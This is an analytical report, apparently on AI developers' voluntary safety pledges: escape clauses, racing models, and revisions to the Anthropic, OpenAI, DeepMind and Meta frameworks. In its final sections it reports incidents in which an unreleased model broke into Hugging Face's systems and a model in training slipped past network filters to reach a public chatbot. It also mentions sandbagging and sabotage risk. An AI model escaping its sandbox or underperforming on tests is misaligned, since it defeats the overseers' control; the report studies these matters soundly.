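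If Zhu's figures reflect a wish to hide bad news, weakening a commitment without mentioning it should count against a developer more than weakening one openly. But innocent oversights would produce some of the same pattern, so a single omission from a list of changes is weak evidence.

How much people should change their minds also depends on what they believed before. Williams and Freund were at first particularly worried by Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. They became less worried, partly because they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause and because the old policy contained an escape clause. Someone who had trusted the pledge completely had more reason to change their mind.

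A developer can be honest about a revision without being careful. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a player who privately learns how much it would gain from an action, announces what it will do, and then acts. The player can build a reputation for doing what it announces, whatever that is. A developer that openly cuts its safety work and then does exactly as much as it promised deserves to be believed when it makes its next announcement, but it may still be unwilling to give up much for safety.

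## Can a pledge that depends on what rivals do still be informative?

A developer that has promised to hold back a dangerous model will be tempted to revise the promise when a rival is about to release a similar model. Customers may switch to the rival during the delay and never return. Careful and careless developers both face this loss, so the wish to revise is weak evidence of which kind a developer is.

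In the worked example, each unit of strictness costs a careless developer 20 and a careful one 10. Suppose this is because both lose 20 in sales, but the careful one values the harm it prevents at 10. A rival then releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards. Criminals can use that model instead, so the careful developer's delay prevents much less harm and its cost rises towards 20. If the competition also doubles the lost sales, each unit costs both types about 40, so no pledge can separate them.

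A competitor-contingent clause makes a developer's duty depend on what its rivals do. It could excuse a careful developer exactly when keeping the promise would be very expensive and would prove little about its care, but it could also give a careless developer an excuse whenever it wanted one.

### Racing and holding back

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of how rivalry reduces caution. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The more safety the winner gave up, the more likely a disaster is. Adding teams or enmity between them can increase the danger. Better information about everyone's capabilities can too, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to give up safety.

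In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as that firm gets further ahead of the threshold. Each firm cares only about its own profits.

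Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety advances at half the speed of racing. If both firms kept level with the threshold, their profits would grow by 10% a year. Racing forever is then worse for both if it brings a steady disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. One firm might still gain by racing while the other holds back, so this comparison alone doesn't settle what they will do.

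Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, in which firms hold back together. They find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can be stable because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favour pacing.

In that middle range, a public promise to slow down if rivals do might help firms settle on pacing. But it wouldn't show which firms were careful. Both firms in this model are what this report calls careless, and they hold back because a disaster would ruin them too.

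The same problem arises in interpreting the events of September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow development of its most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek news report. They may have wanted to protect the public, or they may have feared a disaster that would hurt their own companies. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, suggested another motive, arguing that calls for stricter safety could preserve the leading labs' advantage by letting them write the rules for everyone else.

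Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that works in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal capabilities, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model more information makes things worse. The main difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see. Real developers can too, though perhaps not in time if one of them makes a sudden breakthrough.

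Qi (2026) looks at when two competing firms release their models, in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a draft marked "preliminary and incomplete". Extra development time makes a model better and safer, but the first firm to release gets more of the market. Suppose a model closes 63% of its remaining gap to perfection each year, the first firm gets 60% of the market, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. By Qi's formula, a firm would release after about 2.4 years with no rival and in under nine months with one rival.

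Qi argues that voluntary commitments can keep two firms waiting longer before release if both can see the commitments and detect violations. That is plausible, but Qi's model needs more work. In the draft, both firms release at the same early moment, even though, with the draft's numbers, either would do better to let the other go first and release a better AI model later.

### Promising to be safe if a rival promises too

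*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges that take effect only when both sides make them. Two developers race for a large prize over an average of, say, 100 rounds. In each round, a developer can work safely at a cost, or unsafely at no cost and 1.5 times as fast. If the winner has worked unsafely, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

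Before the race, each developer can offer to sign an agreement to work safely. The agreement holds only if both sign, and signing may cost something. There are five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to sign? | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Works safely if the rival signs too, and otherwise unsafely |
| Punisher | Yes | Does the same, but also punishes a rival that signs and then cuts corners |
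| Independent safe developer | No | Always works safely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always works unsafely |
| False signer | Yes | Always works unsafely |

The punishment slows the violator's development. The other signatory can impose it by giving up some of its own speed, or an outside institution such as the European Union can impose it, in which case the model has no separate punisher strategy. Nobody punishes a developer that takes risks openly, because it never promised anything. Developers tend to copy successful strategies, and Han and colleagues calculate which ones become common.

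The results depend on how likely unsafe work is to end in disaster. With the speeds above, if the risk is below 33%, the developers are better off as a group when they all work unsafely. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Above 78%, safe work spreads without any help.

Punishing all unsafe work is useful in the middle range, but in the low range it discourages fast work that is worth the risk in the model. A regulator would need to know which range it was in, which is hard to tell when a technology is new. Voluntary agreements avoid this problem because developers can decline to sign. Han and colleagues find that agreements backed by punishment lead to good outcomes in all three ranges, and to more safety in the middle range than punishment alone.

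But "good" here means good for the developers. At a disaster risk of 20%, unsafe work yields on average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much as safe work, so it is the better choice in the model. If a disaster also did more harm to outsiders than the whole safe project was worth, safe work would be better overall. The freedom not to sign is therefore a serious weakness when the risks are catastrophic.

The agreement is also much stronger than most AI pledges, because signatories can't rewrite it and lose speed as punishment if they violate it. Without the punishment, a developer could sign falsely and race ahead while its rival stayed slow and safe. The model also has only two developers in each race, whereas two AI companies that signed such an agreement would still have to worry about a third.

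A mutual agreement among developers might also conflict with competition law. According to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that coordination among the big labs could count as restricting output under US antitrust rules. Amodei proposed that the government consider an exemption, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought none was needed.

### The case for an escape clause

Karnofsky defended escape clauses in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He worried that responsible developers would keep their if-then commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, so he thought an early pledge could let a developer stop complying if someone outside the system of commitments was close to building more capable models. He hoped this situation was not imminent, because the next generation's best models would probably come from a few developers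 that had shown interest in such commitments.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) makes a similar argument about trade agreements. A government that promises low tariffs may later face intense pressure from an industry hurt by imports. If it can never raise a tariff, even temporarily, it may refuse to sign or may abandon the whole agreement. An escape clause makes the agreement easier to reach and more durable, but governments must have to give something up to use it, such as compensation to trading partners, or they would use it whenever it suited them.

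We can add such a clause to the worked example. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards before the pledge binds. If that happens, each unit of strictness costs either developer 40. Otherwise it costs 10 or 20, as before. Assume the developer has no other way out of the pledge. For each design, the table gives the version that is best for the careful developer among those that keep careless developers out.

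| Terms of the pledge | Strictness | Careful developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | 2.4 | 18 |
| Clause applies only if an outside body confirms the rival's release | 4 | 30 |
| Developer decides for itself, but pays 60 to use the clause | 3 | 22.5 |
| Developer decides for itself and pays nothing | None works | – |

When an outside body confirms the trigger, a careless developer can't falsely claim that a rival is behaving recklessly. It has a three in four chance of having to do work that costs it 80, so its expected cost is 60 and it doesn't make the pledge. The careful developer's expected cost is 30. The clause also permits a stricter pledge, with an average strictness of 3, compared with 2.4 without the clause. But the public gets no safeguards from the careful developer in the one case in four when a rival is behaving recklessly, which may be when it needs them most.

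A careless developer would pay the fee of 60 whether or not a rival has released something dangerous, because doing the work would always cost it more. A careful developer does the work for 30 in ordinary times and pays the fee only when a rival's release has raised the cost of the work to 120. A signature doesn't help outsiders identify careful developers if invoking the clause is free and the developer alone judges when it applies, because a careless developer can then sign, collect the reward and declare that a rival has released something dangerous.

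A clause is also less useful if its trigger is very likely. If the rival were 90% likely to release its model, a pledge with outside confirmation would need a strictness of 30 to deter careless developers, and probably nobody could write one that strict. Once the rival has released its model, signing the pledge is no burden, so a new signature is not evidence that a developer is careful.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) covers the case where nobody else can check the excuse. It studies a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but may also have a genuine need for the money that only they can judge. Under certain conditions, the best rule is a minimum level of saving, with free choice above it. A developer could likewise promise to maintain a minimum level of safeguards whatever its rivals do, and keep its discretion over anything more. In the example,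 a minimum of 2.4 would be enough to separate the two types.

A developer could also make its clause embarrassing to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested wording under which a developer could continue only after exhausting other ways to reduce the risk. The developer would also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. A company that only wanted to launch on time would find this unpleasant, though it would still decide for itself whether its rivals were dangerous enough to justify using the clause.

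Outsiders can easily see that a rival has released a model, but it is much harder to see how good its safeguards are or what it has not released. Developers have the same difficulty with each other. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (late 2026) that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

OpenAI proposed to base shared capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own models' progress on it. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the figures either, so for now a clause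 triggered by perplexity would depend on what each lab reports about its own models.

### What the current clauses require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has an appendix of commitments for three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
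| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

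The threshold for "highly capable" is high. It is met, roughly, when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI research is so automated that the pace of progress doubles. Anthropic has revised this definition more than once and says the term has been hard to define.

None of the three situations covers a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. The second commitment also stops applying if even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 41%. Even if they all did, Anthropic would need strong evidence of those safeguards for the commitment to apply.

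OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes the opposite default, applying the company's safeguards unless another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened before it lowers its own requirements. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

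These different defaults matter most when nobody is sure what rivals are doing. In that case, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, while Anthropic's extra commitments don't apply, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. OpenAI's clause is therefore better designed to preserve information, and the public acknowledgement gives the company some reason not to use it. But OpenAI still judges the trigger and the overall risk itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

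OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its safety advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when they decide whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore affect a decision without triggering the public acknowledgement.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version.

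Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) treats rivals' conduct as one consideration among several. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it looks at the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It can also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if comparable models have the same level. These provisions don't call for the kind of public acknowledgement that OpenAI promises, so outsiders might never learn how much a rival's behaviour influenced a decision.

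Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses other companies' models mainly for comparison. Meta picks a "reference class" of similar models, including outside ones, to anticipate a new model's risks and choose tests and safeguards. It also promises to publish the reference class's test results, which is useful to outsiders. Comparing models in this way doesn't in itself lower Meta's duties, but Meta defines some thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. If it measures that help against what other models already offer, a rival's release could make Meta's model look less dangerous.

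These differences reflect a choice between two baselines, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A developer can compare its model's risk with a standard fixed at a particular date, or count only the risk that the model adds to what already exists. The Forum says a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could hold a developer back, depending on what others do.

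The second baseline moves as developers release models. If a developer may release any model that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, ten releases that add half a point each would raise it by five points without breaking the rule. Rivals can also lead each other to weaken their safeguards. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strictness 3 and a fourth releases a model with safeguards of strictness 1. If all three had OpenAI's clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above 1, provided it judged that its own change made little difference, even though all three changes together might make a large difference.

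### Would pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic does not promise to pause regardless of what others do. It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would, in its view, lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

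The argument is much weaker for a developer that is ahead. If it has a four-month lead and pauses for three months, nobody overtakes it, and safety researchers gain three months before the most advanced models improve. A pause by the company in third place would delay that improvement less. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, the leader may stop even while its rival races to catch up. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning, since it promises to delay when it has a significant lead and a highly capable model.

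Rivals would also not necessarily carry on while one company paused. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said its decision had nothing to do with any security incidents, so this is not good evidence that one company's pause led to the other's, but it does show that rivals don't always use a competitor's pause to speed up. A six-week delay is weak evidence of what would happen if one company stopped for a year.

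After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz proposed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic release no new top-level models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or someone else plausibly caught up. He thought Anthropic could do this because it was ahead. Anyone could have checked whether OpenAI had released an upgrade, but people could have disagreed about whether someone else had caught up. With this promise, Anthropic would have risked part of a valuable lead without committing itself to fall behind.

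Anthropic's argument for staying in the race leaves out the effect on rivals, who may hurry if a careful developer keeps releasing better models. If each of that developer's launches brings a careless rival's next launch forward by two months, its safeguards and research have to do enough good to make up for that. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect. On the other hand, Google DeepMind (2025) reasonably argues that one company's precautions against theft are worth much less to society if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere.

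The argument has a more basic problem as evidence about a developer's type, which is that anyone can make it. Four companies could each believe they were the most careful, and all four would then have a reason to continue. President Trump has made much the same argument about countries, rejecting calls to slow down on the grounds that China might get ahead. Before outsiders accept the argument from a company, they need to know that the company is more careful than the rivals it would fall behind, which is what its pledge was meant to show.

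If the argument is right, even a careful developer would keep going while a careless rival was close behind, so a developer's failure to pause then is only weak evidence that it is careless. Its behaviour when it is well ahead is better evidence, because it can then slow down without letting a less careful developer take the lead.

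## How have developers' published pledges changed?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, and both have since given themselves more freedom to continue work on a dangerous model. They have also added tests, reports and reviews. The table lists the main changes at the leading developers, with the reasons they gave. The third column shows only whether a change gave the developer more freedom, not whether it was wise.

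| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy, with a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | New | Match safeguards to risk |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial framework and rules out releasing models above "medium" risk | New | Prepare for catastrophic risks |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic (2.0) tests every six months instead of three and widens its escape clause | Looser | Avoid rushed tests |
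| Mar 2025 | Anthropic (2.1) adds a weapons threshold and splits its AI research threshold in two | Stricter | Clarify which abilities need more safeguards |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework and adds a clause about rivals | Mostly looser | Focus on the most severe risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic (2.2) stops promising security against sophisticated insiders | Looser | Called a minor revision |
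| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter | Cover another severe risk |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic (3.0) drops its pause pledge and adds public goals and risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Rivals' conduct and flaws in the old design |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic (3.2) gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside review | Stricter | None in the change log |
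| May 2026 | Anthropic (3.3) revises its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | Track the threat better |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI starts rewriting its framework | Unclear | Models are nearing the top risk level |

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, count 11 others that have followed. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models that existed then, and ASL-3 covered the next, more dangerous level. Anthropic wrote that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, a line quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also called the framework "a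 public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

According to Williams and Freund, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, also let it do so if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This made the whole policy conditional on rivals' behavior, though the clause was in a footnote and the policy kept its language about a public commitment.

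With the second version, Anthropic also published a review of how well it had kept the first. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and doubled the time allowed between tests. Avoiding rushed tests is a plausible reason for the change, since they may well be worse tests, but a company that simply found the schedule inconvenient could give the same reason.

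In 2023 Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but without the full ASL-4 definition it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, although it lacked the "warning sign evaluations" in the original promise. Anthropic showed the change to its 2023 promise in a marked-up PDF but left it out of the summary on its version history page. Zhu later found many such omissions when comparing developers' frameworks with their own accounts of the revisions.

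Eight days before that release, Anthropic amended a footnote on security. The ASL-3 standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to protect its models against theft by a skilled employee. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that protecting against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

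Outsiders should worry most about late revisions like this one. If Anthropic already met the old wording, it gained nothing from the amendment. If it didn't, the amendment let it avoid choosing between delaying a valuable launch and breaking its policy, and Karnofsky's account makes this second case more likely. However, several employees had read the promise in different ways, so it was not very clear even before the change.

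### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (24 February 2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. But its recommendations for the industry now include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own future duty.

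The new policy also created two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable rather than as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall danger from Anthropic's models, which can include models that only employees use, and explains why the company went ahead with them. If the decision to go ahead rests partly on how little a model adds to existing risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

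Other changes attracted less attention. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its risk categories. It also removed a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but said this was becoming hard to establish with confidence. The same day it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had informally promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold, and with it a formal duty that the informal promise partly covered. Considered without the report, the timing looks bad for the company.

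### The pressure to say no

Anthropic's public argument for the change was mainly about rivals, but Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. He thinks the policy worked well when the target was hard but reachable. He credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took work from many departments with different priorities, and he doubts they would have coordinated without a public goal. He is less sure that this was the best use of their time.

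At the next level, by contrast, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing or nearly pausing, perhaps for several years. Everyone involved knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could badly damage the company, which created pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities.

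The evidence was ambiguous enough for that pressure to influence decisions. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a grey zone and expects developers to spend a long time in it. He thinks a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

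The worked example helps show what a developer gives up by removing the consequences. Suppose a careful and a careless developer each have a model that has crossed a threshold, but the test results are open to dispute. A developer that denies the crossing faces an expected loss of 40, because the truth may come out later.

| Safeguards that an admission triggers | Careful developer | Careless developer | What outsiders learn |
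|---|---|---|---|
| None | Admits | Admits | Both models are dangerous |
| Strictness 3 (costs 30 or 60) | Admits | Denies | Who is careful |
| Strictness 10 (costs 100 or 200) | Denies | Denies | Nothing |

Karnofsky complains that Anthropic's old policy made it hard for the company to be frank about its models, because a bad conclusion would force a pause. Version 3.0 eased that pressure, and he expects the Risk Reports to be more honest as a result. But an admission with few consequences tells outsiders little about what a developer would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic could have given them better evidence by attaching demanding but achievable safeguards to each threshold.

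Williams and Freund suggest some modest commitments of this sort that Anthropic could have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. They still prefer version 3.0 to the two alternatives they consider. One was to keep the pledge and pause, which would have meant falling behind. The other was to keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk.

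### Did people rely on the old policy?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. One critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the company's safety policy bound it as ropes bound Ulysses to the mast. Others say that people made career decisions based on such assurances.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people this impression and is responsible for it. But he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or who made important plans as a result, and he can't recall coming across such a case himself. Williams and Freund largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they think the company let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them.

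The evidence about particular conversations is mostly recollection, but there is better evidence that Anthropic benefited from its reputation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When they accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He doesn't say how many cited the pause pledge, but it probably attracted some of them, since it was the best-known promise in the first published policy of this kind.

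If engineers joined because of the pledge, it worked as a signal to them in 2023 and 2024, regardless of the footnote. Engineers who join now can give the company's next promise less weight. Most of the company's loss is therefore still to come, and its size depends on how many recruits follow the debate.

Karnofsky rejects the objection that Anthropic could revise its policy at "anytime", because he started pushing for one change in February 2025, a year before it happened. That is a fair point about *q*, the chance that a developer can drop a pledge before it binds. If pledges start to bind at an even rate over the next two years and a revision takes one year, half of them will bind before they can be revised, so *q* is only 0.5. But Anthropic seems to have needed much less effort for the security footnote of May 2025, and Karnofsky would like future revisions to be easier.

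He also explains why Anthropic didn't wait until the old terms were about to bind. He thinks a last-minute change would have encouraged other developers to treat such commitments as disposable, and the old requirements were distorting the company's daily work. The revision came early for the stronger safeguards but late for the research threshold, which Anthropic was already struggling to rule out.

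### What Anthropic did with its new freedom

Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change any of it. If he is right, Anthropic's actions under the plan are better evidence of how careful it is than the plan's wording.

Several of the later changes added oversight. Version 3.1, of 2 April, confirmed that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but added no duty. Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports, gave it the power to approve the reviewers and required regular briefings for it. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that the policy required independent review only under narrow conditions. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so outsiders still depend on the Trust's willingness to request a review. Anthropic's *Risk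 Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to two thresholds, to redactions and to the review of the reports.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic also committed to working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, and by November it had begun working with some. This may be the most informative of its new promises, because letting such people in is riskier for a company with more to hide. How much the promise reveals depends on what the evaluators may publish and whether Anthropic can dismiss them.

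The Roadmap has a short record. Within six weeks of version 3.0, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects it had listed as a goal, although launching projects is much easier than finishing them. A harder goal was to find ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

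Anthropic chose that goal and judged its own success, so a careless developer might have done as well by choosing easy goals. But Anthropic had also said it was only moderately confident of succeeding, and outsiders can check such statements against its record over time. If it had a 70% chance of meeting each of ten independent goals, it would meet all ten less than 3% of the time, so a perfect record would suggest that the goals were easier than it had said.

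In November Anthropic made an admission that would have had serious consequences for it under its old policy. In the 2 November version of its stock market filing, it warned that it might be approaching its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. On 10 November it updated the filing to say that investors should consider the threshold already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report.

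This fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be frank. In February, under the old rules, the company had said that its best model did not cross even the lower threshold for AI research. Nine months later it accepted that it should treat the higher threshold as crossed. But its models had also improved a great deal by then, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons not to understate a risk. The admission had some consequences, since Anthropic's policy ties this threshold to additional safety measures, including work on much stronger security, but it did not require a pause.

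Anthropic has meanwhile returned to the question of speed, but as a matter for governments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry must slow down. He also makes a pledge of sorts, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the pledge has no test or threshold attached.

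### OpenAI's looser text

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, which limited the development and release of models according to their level of risk. OpenAI said it would not release any model that scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 it replaced this with a rule that it may release a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both rules take safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But the new rule relies on the word "sufficiently" instead of a level on a published scale, which leaves more to the judgement of OpenAI's leaders. A board committee oversees these leaders, who can reject their safety advisers' recommendations.

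The 2025 version also narrowed the list of dangers. OpenAI now prioritises a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political campaigning. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new group of research topics, which do not trigger safeguards. That group also includes some dangers the first framework had hardly addressed, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

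Fortune reported that several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the changes voluntarily, while others worried about the changes that loosened its commitments, including the new clause about rivals.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters on any task that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these tasks one by one to decide which could resume.

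On 7 August OpenAI determined that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyberattack capability for a different model, Astra. The evidence was preliminary, and OpenAI had not formally classified the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It still stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

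OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold. The company had also extended monitoring to many previously unmonitored runs. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

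A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI had told a model in training to complete a search task using a stored copy of the web, but the model found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In the same period, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

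These acts are better evidence than any text because OpenAI lost time and computing power whether or not anyone believed its promises. The August decision also fits the middle row of the table above. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, so the company had a strong reason to conclude that Astra was below that level, and the evidence was uncertain enough to allow that conclusion. OpenAI accepted the restrictions anyway, which shows that an old-style threshold can still affect a developer's conduct when following it becomes burdensome.

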